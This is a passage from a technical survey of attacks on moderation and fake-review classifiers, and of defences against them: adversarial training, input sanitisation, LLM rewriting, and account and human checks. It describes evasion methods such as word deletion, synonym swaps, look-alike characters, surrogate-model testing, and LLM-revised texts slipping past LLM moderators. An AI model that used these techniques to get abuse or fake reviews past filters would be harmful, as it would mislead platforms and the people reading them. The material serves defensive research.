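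In this example, the edit changes the outcome only if the other evidence adds up to at least 0.8 and less than 2.5. Below that range the site publishes both versions of the review, and above it the site withholds both. The success rate against the text classifier alone therefore overstates how many extra fake reviews would appear. The size of the overstatement depends on what the site knows about its reviewers.

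A fake review can also be published and still have little influence. Yelp moves reviews that its software flags as untrustworthy to a separate page and leaves them out of a business's star rating. Amazon labels reviews by people who bought the product on its site.

### What attackers can learn from a rejection

Non-text checks also make it harder to find the words that determine the classifier's decision. The search algorithms rely on a changed response being due to a changed word. If a site rejects a review because of the account that posted it, the author may wrongly blame the wording and keep editing it. A site reveals even less if it waits a day before publishing, or hides a review from everyone except its author.

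Querying a review site is also harder than querying a paid service. At the price that Hartmann and colleagues list for Amazon's service, 46 queries with a 1,200-character review would cost about five cents. On a review site, the attacker has to post a review for each query. Hosseini and colleagues suggested that a moderation system temporarily block users who repeatedly fail its check. If a site suspended an account after three rejections, an attacker who expected 46 rejections would need 16 accounts, and each new account would look suspicious.

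Blocking doesn't help against someone who tests edits on a substitute model and posts only the final version. It can also punish honest people, because a customer whose genuine review keeps disappearing may well reword it, and that looks much the same as an attack.

### An analogy from social bots

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) gives an idea of how much non-text evidence can contribute, though only by analogy, because it studies automated Twitter accounts and contains no reviews. It used 2,432 hand-labelled accounts, 43% of them bots. One detector used 12 measurements of the text in a profile and a sample tweet, such as the number of links and hashtags. Another used 24 facts about the account, including its age, follower counts and how complete its profile was.

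Katyal then rewrote the bots' tweets so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters resembled those in human tweets. The text-only detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the behaviour-based detector stayed at 0.981. Combining text and behaviour gave 0.984, only 0.003 higher than behaviour alone.

Word edits could not affect the behaviour-based detector, because none of its measurements used the tweets. Even without them, it was more accurate than the text-only detector. At the usual threshold, it missed 12% of the bots and wrongly flagged 3% of the human accounts, while the text-only detector missed 32% and wrongly flagged 13%.

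The rewriting was fairly gentle. It left vocabulary and phrasing alone, and Katyal did not use a language model. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from human accounts, and the text-only detector's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. But that detector only counted surface features. One that processed the words might have started from a higher AUC, and we can't tell from these results how much rewriting would have lowered it.

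Behavioural evidence is probably less useful today than the detector's score suggests. The accounts date from 2017 and 2018, when 46% of the human accounts in the collection had a verified badge and only 1% of the bots did. Twitter, now X, has since started selling the badge. People labelled the accounts by looking at the profiles, so they may have relied on some of the same clues as the detector, which would inflate its score. Bot operators can also buy old accounts that already have a posting history.

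Paid reviewers may be harder to detect than bots. A seller can recruit ordinary customers, have them buy the product and refund them privately. Such a reviewer has an old account, a varied history and a real purchase. The account may not look suspicious on its own, so the site would have to find a pattern across many reviewers or obtain evidence of the payments.

Behavioural evidence is less decisive for abusive posts than for fake reviews. A person with a ten-year-old account and hundreds of friendly comments can still write a threat, and the threat breaks the rules whoever posts it. Account history can help a platform decide which posts to examine first, but a person or a classifier still has to judge the words. Edits that mislead a text classifier therefore threaten abuse filters more directly than they threaten fake-review filters.

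### Human reviewers and user reports

Many platforms have people check some of the classifier's decisions. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software screens every post and human moderators handle those that are ambiguous, high-risk or contested. Other sites send every flagged post to a moderator, together with its score. Sites with little money may automatically delete every post that scores above a threshold. Jigsaw advised against using Perspective for fully automated moderation, and *The New York Times* planned to use it to flag comments for its moderators.

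Human review can force an attacker to lower a post's score further. Suppose a platform removes posts that score above 0.9, publishes those below 0.3 and sends the rest to moderators. An edit that lowers an abusive post's score from 0.95 to 0.45 would count as a success in a laboratory test with a threshold of 0.5. On this platform, the edit only sends the post to a moderator, who can still see that it is abusive. The score has to fall by more than 0.65 for the post to be published without a human check. The strongest edits in the 2017 tests of Perspective lowered scores by that much.

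Readers provide another check by reporting posts after publication. An abusive post has to remain hurtful to serve its purpose, so its target can recognise and report it. Reporting works much less well for fake reviews, because a convincing one gives its readers no reason to complain. The people most likely to report it are the business's rivals, who might also report honest reviews.

Laws on fake reviews also focus on where a review came from. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. A site does not break the rule merely by hosting such reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025, and it also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps against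 fake ones. The regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Rewording a fake review to get past a filter does not change whether it is illegal in either country.

### Language models take over more of the work

Large platforms are now giving language models much of the work that older classifiers and human moderators used to do. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on outside companies. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools use large language models, and the outside companies include Accenture, which supplies human moderators.

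In early tests, the new systems found twice as much content offering sexual services as Meta's review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Meta says it will introduce each system only after that system consistently outperforms the current methods.

In one of Meta's examples, a system used account behaviour instead of wording to stop an account takeover. It detected a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a human reviewer on its own. If such systems also combine a post's text with its author's history, changing a few words will achieve less than it does against a classifier that uses only text.

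Meta's shift to AI review has moved quickly since then. In June, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta's goal is more than 90% by the end of the year, but only for certain kinds of content.

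Language models should handle misspelled or missing words better than older filters do. Shukla and colleagues gave several language models Twitch's rules and the same kinds of messages, and the models caught far more of the hateful ones than AutoMod did. In tests by Sultana and colleagues, small untargeted edits almost never misled the language models. But in *EvoHarmBench* (2026), the strongest moderator tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, let through 73% of harmful texts that another language model had repeatedly revised. Meta's announcement gives no results for posts reworded to evade its systems.

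Meta says people will continue to make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against account closures and on reports to the police. Appeals help users whom the software has wrongly punished, but they don't reveal abusive posts or fake reviews that it has missed, because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal. To find these, a platform needs reports from users or regular human checks of posts that its software has approved.

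## Training classifiers to cope with missing and altered words

Developers can make a text classifier harder to mislead by changing how they train it, whereas account checks and human moderators only limit the damage when someone misleads it. The earliest training method designed to handle missing words applies to linear models, where the most harmful deletions are easy to work out.

### Preparing for the worst deletions

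Globerson and Roweis train a classifier as though an opponent will delete K words from every text it classifies. The opponent knows the classifier's weights and, for each text, picks the words whose deletion hurts the classifier most.

They start from the support vector machine, which learns by keeping its *hinge loss* small. Let x be the word counts of a text, w the weights, and y the correct label, which is +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y w·x), where w·x is the text's total score. It is zero once the score lies at least 1 on the correct side of the threshold. Globerson and Roweis replace it with the worst-case loss

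max(0, 1 − y w·x + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct verdict. Training then treats every text as if its K most helpful words had already gone.

In the restaurant review used earlier, both models gave a score of +0.6. The first relied on "excellent" (+1.6) and three other words, and the second on twelve words worth 0.05 each. The ordinary loss is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for both, so it doesn't favour either. With K = 1, the worst-case loss is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0 for the first model and 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 for the second. With K = 3, it is 2.9 and 0.55. Training on the worst-case loss therefore pushes the weights towards those of the second model.

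Listing every possible set of deletions during training would take far too long, so Globerson and Roweis calculate s using a cutoff, z. They add K × z to the total amount by which the contributions exceed z. The smallest result over all cutoffs is exactly s. In the restaurant review with K = 1, a cutoff of 0 gives 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5, a cutoff of 2 gives 2.0, and a cutoff of 0.9 gives the minimum, 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, which is the contribution of "excellent". Because training is already a minimisation problem, standard optimisation software can choose the weights and the cutoffs together.

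Globerson and Roweis tested the method on two email collections, a public one with 57 terms and one from an author's mailbox with 185. For each, they trained on 50 emails and tested on 300 from which they had randomly deleted terms. On the public collection, their classifier made fewer errors than a support vector machine even when no terms were missing, perhaps because an ordinary classifier easily overfits 50 emails. On the other collection, it did better up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

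These tests used random deletions, so they don't measure protection against the opponent that the training assumes. The defender also has to choose K. In a similar test on handwritten digits, Globerson and Roweis chose it using held-out images with as many missing pixels as the test images, but the developer of a review filter wouldn't know in advance how many words people will remove.

The method also requires much more computation on large collections, because it adds a variable for each vocabulary word for every training text. With 50 emails and 185 terms, it needs 9,250 variables, compared with 235 for an ordinary support vector machine. Globerson and Roweis considered about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features feasible in 2006. A collection of 2,000 reviews with a 20,000-word vocabulary would need 40 million variables. Faster computers can handle larger collections, but the method still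 relies on a linear score.

### Limiting the weight of each word

Dekel and Shamir also train against an opponent who deletes words, but they cap the size of every weight, which forces the classifier to draw on many words. If no weight may exceed 0.5, deleting one word can lower a score by at most 0.5. A review with a margin of 0.6 then keeps its label no matter which single word the opponent deletes.

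Dekel and Shamir compared their classifier with a support vector machine on 1,000 artificial examples with 20 ordinary features. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, then added two features that each equalled the label after flipping. The support vector machine made no mistakes when one of these two features was missing from the test data. When both were missing, its error rate rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on them. Dekel and Shamir's classifier had an error rate of 22%, slightly above the 20% that the flipped labels made unavoidable.

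Developers can also use this method with a value for each word that reflects its importance. The opponent may then delete words up to a fixed total value, and the classifier has to keep a margin proportional to the total value of the words that remain. This could suit a review filter whose developers already know that a few words provide most of the evidence, but they need a way to set the values. For spam, Dekel and Shamir estimated each term's value from how much information it gave about the label.

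Their main version is a linear program, another standard type of optimisation problem, and it too needs variables for every word in every text. In their larger tests they had to split the training data into chunks and average the resulting weights. A faster version handles one example at a time. It removes the words whose loss does the most harm and, if the margin is then too small, adjusts the weights of the remaining words. It then lowers any weight above the cap to the cap. The final classifier averages the weights from all the steps. Dekel and Shamir found that the faster version seemed somewhat less accurate.

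The linear program made clearly fewer errors than Globerson and Roweis's method in their random-deletion test. Dekel and Shamir also ran the test that was missing in 2006, in which a greedy opponent deleted the most valuable features of each email. Both of their versions did better than the support vector machine. They tested up to 50 random deletions on spam but only about six chosen by the opponent, which suggests how much more harm chosen deletions do than random ones.

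### Training on randomly deleted words

Training becomes much cheaper if the deletions are random. In the simplest version, developers make several copies of each training text, delete words from them at random and keep the original label. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, worked out how to get the effect of infinitely many copies without making any. Each word disappears with probability q, and the counts of the surviving words go up so that the average count stays the same. With a squared loss, the average over all possible deletions is

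(w·x − y)² + q / (1 − q) × (sum of the squared contributions).

The second term penalises reliance on a few words. For the restaurant review, the squared contributions add up to 5.22 in the concentrated model and 0.03 in the spread one. If q is 0.5, the average loss is 0.16 + 5.22 = 5.38 for the concentrated model and 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19 for the spread one. Random deletion therefore also favours spreading the weight over many words, without any search for harmful ones. Training time grows only in proportion to the number of texts.

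Van der Maaten and colleagues tested training with deleted words on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, using about 2,000 training reviews for each type of product. It cut the error rate by up to 22% compared with ordinary training. Deleting 80% to 90% of the words worked best, because few words in a review express an opinion and heavy deletion keeps the classifier from relying on the irrelevant ones. Errors rose steeply when more than 90% were deleted.

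The test reviews were complete, so this is a gain in clean accuracy and not a measure of resistance to deletion. It is still useful to know that a defence can improve ordinary performance, since developers often expect to pay for robustness with accuracy. They can also combine this kind of training with other defences. (Deleting words at random when classifying a text, rather than during training, is a separate technique that can provide guarantees.)

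Van der Maaten and colleagues chose random deletion partly because they considered worst-case deletion much rarer in practice. That assumption is reasonable when a sensor breaks or an author happens to use a different word, but not when someone keeps editing a post until it gets past the filter.

If the restaurant review has 40 words, deleting one at random reverses the concentrated model's classification only if the word is "excellent" or "friendly", a 5% chance. An opponent who knows the weights can reverse it every time. A classifier can therefore withstand nearly all random deletions and still fail when an opponent chooses the word. Worst-case training addresses this directly, but it makes the classifier learn to do without the best evidence in every text, including the great majority that nobody has edited. If K is too large, the classifier may learn to neglect words that are good evidence.

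### Adversarial training for neural networks

Since nobody can calculate the worst deletions for a neural network by sorting words, developers use attacks to find harmful edits and train on those. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary labelled texts.
2. Run an attack on some of the training texts until the classifier gets them wrong.
3. Give each edited text the label of its original.
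4. Train the classifier on the original and edited texts together.
5. Attack the new classifier and repeat, because it will have different weak points.

Training on edits found by an attack has the same aim as Globerson and Roweis's method, which is to minimise the loss under the most harmful permitted edit. Their method calculates the highest loss exactly, but an attack on a neural network finds only some of the harmful edits. The classifier may still have a high loss on an edit the attack missed, even if its loss is low on every edit in its training data.

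Step 3 assumes that an edit doesn't change a review's correct label, but the human checks of edited reviews showed this to be doubtful. If an attack deletes "not" from "not good" and the review keeps its negative label, the classifier learns to treat "good" as negative. Developers can limit such errors by restricting the edits or having people check a sample, but stricter rules leave fewer edits to learn from.

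Ren and colleagues tested adversarial training with their synonym attack, PWWS. They added up to 4,000 edited reviews to the 25,000 IMDB film reviews on which they trained a convolutional network. The more edited reviews they added, the more accurately the network classified edited reviews, including those produced by other attacks. Its accuracy on unedited reviews also improved. Lowd and Meek had similarly found that spam filters recovered after retraining on disguised messages.

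However, Ren and colleagues don't say whether they attacked the network again after retraining it. For any defence of this kind, retesting on texts that fooled the old classifier shows how many old attacks have stopped working. But a real attacker would search for new edits, and only a fresh attack on the retrained classifier shows whether those have become harder to find.

### Shifting word vectors instead of changing words

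Running an attack on every training text is slow. In an earlier comparison, leave-one-out needed roughly 240 queries per review against BERT. At that rate, one pass over 25,000 reviews would take about six million queries. Many developers therefore alter the embeddings (word vectors) instead of the words.

The *fast gradient method* calculates the gradient g of the loss for these embeddings and adds the shift

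r = ε × g / (length of g),

where ε sets the size of the shift. This moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The network trains on the shifted version with the original label. Each training step needs only one extra calculation of the output and gradient, and no search.

Training on shifted embeddings may not protect a classifier against missing words, and the published results for replaced words are mixed. A shifted embedding usually corresponds to no real word, so the classifier trains on inputs that no attacker could submit. The shift also changes many words slightly, whereas a deletion removes one word completely.

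### Switching off attention heads

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* compares both kinds of adversarial training with a defence that needs no retraining and switches off some of the attention heads that pass information between words. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa in the study have 144 heads each. The researchers attacked each classifier by replacing words and collected the texts that fooled it. They set the output of one head at a time to zero. If that reduced the loss on the attacked texts, the head had helped the attack succeed, and they left it off.

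The study uses Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection. On Jigsaw, switching off a single attention head raised accuracy on the attacked texts by 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa and 50.5 for BERT. On ToxiGen, the gain was about 23.5 points for each model. Heads chosen using half of the attacked texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one point.

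The table compares the defences, with two heads switched off. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on clean texts and the second is accuracy on the attacked texts.

| Classifier and collection | No defence | Two heads off | Shifted word vectors | Edited texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0.0% | 94.7%, 66.0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0.0% | 93.9%, 73.1% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% |
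| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 81.4%, 29.1% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0.0% | 85.5%, 29.8% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% |

The undefended classifiers score close to zero because the attacked texts include only those on which the attack had already succeeded. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, that was 2,415 of 7,400 comments. The 70.4-point gain applies only to those comments.

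On ToxiGen, adding edited texts to the training data worked much better than switching off heads and even raised clean accuracy slightly. On Jigsaw, it lowered clean accuracy by 6 points with BERT and 11 with RoBERTa. The paper attributes the difference to how each network had learned its task. On Jigsaw, the networks relied heavily on one head to recognise toxic comments, and the attack exploited the same head. On ToxiGen, they relied on many heads, so retraining could adapt them to the edited texts without damaging any crucial part. This resembles the contrast between concentrated and spread weights in a linear model.

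Training with shifted word vectors was unstable on Jigsaw. BERT's accuracy on the attacked texts reached 42.7% after three passes through the training data, then fell to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0% after one pass to 12.4% after two. BERT's clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points in its fourth pass, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The table shows the best pass in each case, which a developer could find only by testing against attacks.

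### What the missing heads had been doing

According to the study's summary, switching off heads lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. That holds for Jigsaw's natural mix of comments, of which only 7.9% are toxic. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, switching off RoBERTa's most important head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. When 90% of the comments were toxic, switching off two heads lowered it by 36.9 points.

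The drop in accuracy grows because the heads mainly recognise toxic comments. Without them, the network labels many more comments harmless. This lowers accuracy only slightly on the natural mix, where 92% of comments are harmless.

The benefit, by contrast, shrinks as the share of toxic comments grows. With two heads turned off, RoBERTa gained 87.1 points on attacked Jigsaw comments when 10% of them were toxic, but only 9.9 points when 90% were. The gains in between fall almost in a straight line, which suggests practically no gain on toxic comments alone. BERT shows the same pattern. So on Jigsaw the defence mostly corrects errors on harmless comments that an attack had caused the network to flag. People who post abuse want the network to pass toxic comments as harmless, and this defence would probably help them.

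The ToxiGen results are more encouraging in this respect. When 90% of the texts were toxic, the gain was still 15.5 points for BERT and 38.4 for RoBERTa, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. But the tests reuse the texts that fooled the original networks. Someone who knew which attention heads were switched off could attack the altered network, and the study doesn't measure how often that would succeed.

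### Edits that were not in the training data

A moderation filter has to handle misspellings, synonyms, missing words and rephrased sentences, but adversarial training usually covers only some of these. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well defences against one kind of edit work against others. Their datasets contain hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The table shows attack success rates (lower is better) for BERT on 6,425 short posts about news events, which it had to classify as rumours or non-rumours.

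| Defence | Misspellings | Close synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Shifted word vectors (a 2025 method) | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Rephrased copies | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

Plain adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rates by 4 to 12 points, and the word-vector method hardly changed them. These improvements are far smaller than those in the toxicity study. The two studies use different attacks, texts and training settings, but the gap may also be partly because Chai and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the details of the detector.

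The defence in the last row is their own. A language model writes several new versions of the post that keep its meaning, BERT scores all of them along with the post itself, and the average score decides. An edit that fools BERT in one wording is unlikely to survive in every other wording. If the scores have variance σ² and their expected value lies on the correct side of the threshold at a distance δ, then with N new versions

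probability of a correct verdict ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) × δ²].

For a harmful post with an expected score of 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives a minimum chance of detection of zero when the classifier scores the post alone, and 90% when it also scores nine new versions. However, the formula assumes that the scores' errors are unrelated. Versions of one post from the same language model probably share some errors, so each extra version should help less than the formula implies.

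Rephrasing also can't restore deleted evidence. If someone deletes the only insult from a post, every faithful rephrasing will lack it too. None of Chai and colleagues' attacks works by deletion alone.

The full system adds four more detectors to BERT and learns how much weight to give each score. It gives less weight to detectors whose scores vary widely between versions of the same post, and to versions on which the detectors disagree. Adversarial training then alternates between improving the detectors and improving the weights, using separate data for each. If both learned from the same texts, the weights would favour detectors that had merely memorised those texts.

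Chai and colleagues trained this system on misspellings, close synonyms and rephrasing, then also tested it on the mixed attack, which it had not seen in training. The familiar attacks succeeded on 10.6% of posts and the mixed attack on 13.2%. Adversarial training made a modest difference, as the rates without it were 13.6% and 16.8%. The extra detectors mattered more, as the rates with BERT as the only detector were 14.9% and 30.7%.

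The jump from 14.9% to 30.7% may partly reflect the strength of the mixed attack, which was also the most successful against undefended BERT. A better comparison is with BERT using rephrased copies in the table above, which apparently had no adversarial training and was fooled by the mixed attack on 31.9% of posts. Training against the other three attacks seems to have lowered that rate by only about one point, while it lowered the average success rate of those three from about 19% to 15%. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments differ in other details, but it suggests that the variety of detectors protected the full system against unfamiliar edits more than the adversarial training did.

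This method makes the filter slower and more expensive, because a language model has to write several new versions of each post and five detectors have to score every version. A platform could use it only for posts whose first score falls near the threshold, but an attacker who pushed the score far enough from the threshold would then avoid the extra check.

Adversarial training offers little protection against a thorough search for word edits that fool the classifier. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extended a beam-search attack so that it can delete words as well as replace them. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against misinformation classifiers, including an adversarially trained RoBERTa.

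### Robustness and model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested whether larger language models, which make fewer mistakes on ordinary text, are also harder to mislead. The tests covered classifiers of many sizes, including ones for IMDB film reviews and spam. The attack uses gradients to find a string of tokens that changes the classification when added to a text. It doesn't delete words, so the results are only indirect evidence about deletion.

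Model size alone gave no reliable protection. Among classifiers built on Qwen2.5, a family of open models, larger ones were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam. Size made no difference on a simple task about word length. A larger model may learn a task better and still rely on features that an attacker can change.

Larger models gained more from adversarial training because they needed fewer attacked examples to learn from. The paper uses this to explain why robustness rose steadily with size in chat versions of Qwen2.5 on a test with harmful requests. The rise probably occurred because these versions had already been through safety training. A developer with a large model should therefore still train it on attacks, and can expect more benefit from each example.

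The toxicity study also attacked Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. With access to the model's gradients, the attack succeeded on 80.5% of ToxiGen texts, against 69.1% for BERT and 60.8% for RoBERTa. The larger model was still vulnerable to small word changes, but these rates aren't strictly comparable. Llama Guard 2 classified only 69.2% of unedited texts correctly, so its attack rate must come from a different selection of texts or include some that it already got wrong.

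Llama Guard 2 resisted most edits made to fool other models. Of the edited ToxiGen texts that fooled BERT or RoBERTa, at most 15% also misled it. Among toxic texts alone, the share was 31% to 42%. Someone who tests edits on a small public model before posting would fail more often than not, but could still expect to get an abusive post through after several attempts.

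## Correcting or rewriting the text before it is classified

*Input sanitisation* corrects, normalises or rewrites each review or post before the classifier scores it. Because the classifier itself doesn't change, a platform can use this defence with a classifier it can't retrain, such as one it rents from another company. The mildest methods replace single characters, and the strongest rewrite the whole text. Stronger methods can undo more kinds of edit, but they also alter more of what honest people wrote.

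### Normalising characters

Someone can disguise the word "trash" by swapping a letter for a look-alike from another alphabet. A reader notices nothing, but a computer stores the two letters as different symbols, so the classifier receives an unfamiliar word. Chai and colleagues cite an attack by Aggarwal and Vishwakarma that used look-alike and invisible characters to cut the accuracy of one hate-speech classifier from 91.8% to 13.1%.

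A normaliser uses a fixed table to replace each look-alike character with the usual letter, and it removes invisible characters. If the table is complete, this restores the original word exactly. But it can also garble words that people intentionally write in other alphabets. For example, a Russian dish named in Cyrillic in an English review would become a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin letters. A more careful rule converts look-alikes only inside words that mix alphabets.

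Some disguises are too varied to reverse with a lookup table. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) presents a Korean test collection that pairs neutral and toxic sentences with disguised versions of both. One task is to restore a disguised neutral sentence, and another is to restore a disguised toxic sentence and remove its toxicity in the same step. The second task might suit a tool that helps people rephrase their posts, but doing it before a moderation filter runs would hide the abuse the filter is supposed to find.

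### Correcting spelling

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a spelling corrector before a sentiment classifier. The corrector outputs a known word for each word in a sentence. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. A recurrent network then uses the neighbouring words to predict the intended one. Pruthi and colleagues trained the corrector on film-review sentences that they had misspelled at random.

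The attacker could add, drop, replace or swap letters inside a word, and tried every permitted edit until one changed the classification. A single edit halved BERT's accuracy. People still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 misspelled reviews that had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones.

The corrector had a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling a word it didn't recognise: leaving the word unchanged, passing it to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary, or replacing it with the neutral word "a". The table gives BERT's accuracy.

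| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Existing spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector with a second corrector | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Substituting "a" for unknown words gave the best protection, although it got more words wrong than consulting the second corrector (10.6% against 6.9%). Pruthi and colleagues explain that this substitution leaves the attacker fewer options. If the corrector passes on unknown words unchanged, each new misspelling gives BERT a different input, and the attacker can try them all. They misspelled a word in every permitted way and counted the distinct inputs that reached the classifier. On average, the number of distinct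 inputs was 30.3% of the number of misspellings when unknown words stayed unchanged, and 11.3% when they became "a".

Replacing an unknown word with "a" has much the same effect as deleting it. In a test of whether two sentences meant the same thing, this replacement lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited text from 89% to 84% because it overwrote correctly spelled names. The attack didn't edit words of fewer than four letters, so the results don't cover edits to "not".

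Recovery in other settings has been less consistent. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports five tests in which classifiers correctly labelled 39% to 78% of attacked emails after text cleaning.

### Mapping synonyms to one form

A spelling corrector has nothing to correct when an attacker replaces one real word with another. A synonym mapper rewrites the text so that words with similar meanings become the same word. If "inexpensive", "low-cost" and "cheap" all become "cheap", swapping one for another doesn't change the classifier's input.

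Mapping every word would remove much of the text's nuance, so frequency-guided word substitution replaces only words that are rare in the training data, each with a more common synonym. This suits attacks such as TextFooler, whose replacements were far rarer than the original words. It is much less effective against an attacker who uses common synonyms, a weakness that Chai and colleagues see in defences of this type generally.

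Mapping words to synonyms before classification can change the sentiment of a review that nobody attacked, because some synonyms differ slightly in meaning. A guest who calls a hotel "inexpensive" is probably pleased, but one who calls it "cheap" may be complaining about quality.

### Rewriting the whole text

A rewriting model produces a new version of the whole text, so in principle it can undo misspellings, odd synonyms and added words together. An early version, published by Li, Song and Qiu in 2023, masked random words in several copies of the text, had a language model fill the blanks, and classified the results. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes this method as the forerunner of later cleaners. One of these, DiffuseDef, cleans the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of its words. It adds random noise to the representation, removes the noise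 in steps and combines several results.

Random masking also hides words that nobody tampered with. A language model can fill the blank in "The food was ___" with "good" as easily as with "bad".

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), Gupta, Blum and colleagues trained a model specifically to reverse attacks. They ran TextFooler on the training texts and kept every intermediate version as well as the final one. They then trained their rewriter, based on Google's T5 language model, to turn each version back into the original. They also trained it on unaltered texts paired with themselves, so that it would learn to leave such texts unchanged.

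They tested the rewriter in front of BERT on four datasets. Two contain film-review sentences to classify by sentiment, one contains news articles to classify by topic, and the fourth, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences for which BERT must decide whether one follows from the other. The five attacks were TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, which replace words, DeepWordBug, which misspells them, and TextBugger, which does both. Each pair of figures in the table compares BERT without and with the rewriter. The last two columns show the share of attacks that failed, which is slightly higher than accuracy under attack because it leaves out texts that BERT got wrong before any attack.

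| Task | Clean accuracy | TextFooler attacks that failed | Average for five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.4%, 92.0% | 4.8%, 24.0% | 20.4%, 29.4% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 84.2%, 84.3% | 10.7%, 21.1% | 25.5%, 32.9% |
| News topics | 94.9%, 94.7% | 18.2%, 73.0% | 46.6%, 67.6% |
| MNLI | 83.5%, 83.0% | 1.1%, 16.1% | 6.2%, 13.3% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered text by at most half a percentage point, far less than most of the other defences in the comparison. It worked well for classifying news topics, probably because many words in an article point to its subject. On film reviews, about three quarters of TextFooler's attacks still succeeded. The test was demanding because the attacks could query the protected system without limit and keep editing until something worked.

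BAE's success rate on film reviews hardly changed. It chooses replacements with a language model, so the new words tend to fit their surroundings and may be hard for the rewriter to detect. Increasing the rewriter's size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised the average share of failed attacks on SST-2 from 29.4% to 45.9%.

### Cleaning with large language models

General language models can rewrite text without any training on attacks. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to clean news articles that TextFooler had edited. BERT's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 81.3%, but their instructions gave GPT-3.5 the correct category, which a real filter wouldn't have. When they asked only for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%, which is still a large improvement and a much fairer estimate.

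In *Large Language Model Sentinel*, Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) told a language model the classification task but not the answer, and asked it to leave natural sentences alone and repair attacked ones with as few changes as possible. On film-review sentences, this cut the success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5 from 56.0% to 23.8%, and that of a stronger version from 75.2% to 48.9%. The model making the repairs at first missed some crude edits, such as a sad face at the end of a favourable sentence, but it caught most of them once Lin and colleagues told it what to look for.

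They then had an attacking model and the cleaner take turns editing the same sentences. Accuracy was 96% after the first cleaning, fell to 56% after the attacker edited the cleaned sentences, and recovered to 84% after another cleaning. Neither side had won after five rounds. The higher figures are the relevant ones because a platform cleans each post on arrival. However, the attacker was only following an instruction to change at most two letters. Unlike the attacks on Gupta and colleagues' rewriter, it did not search for edits that would survive cleaning.

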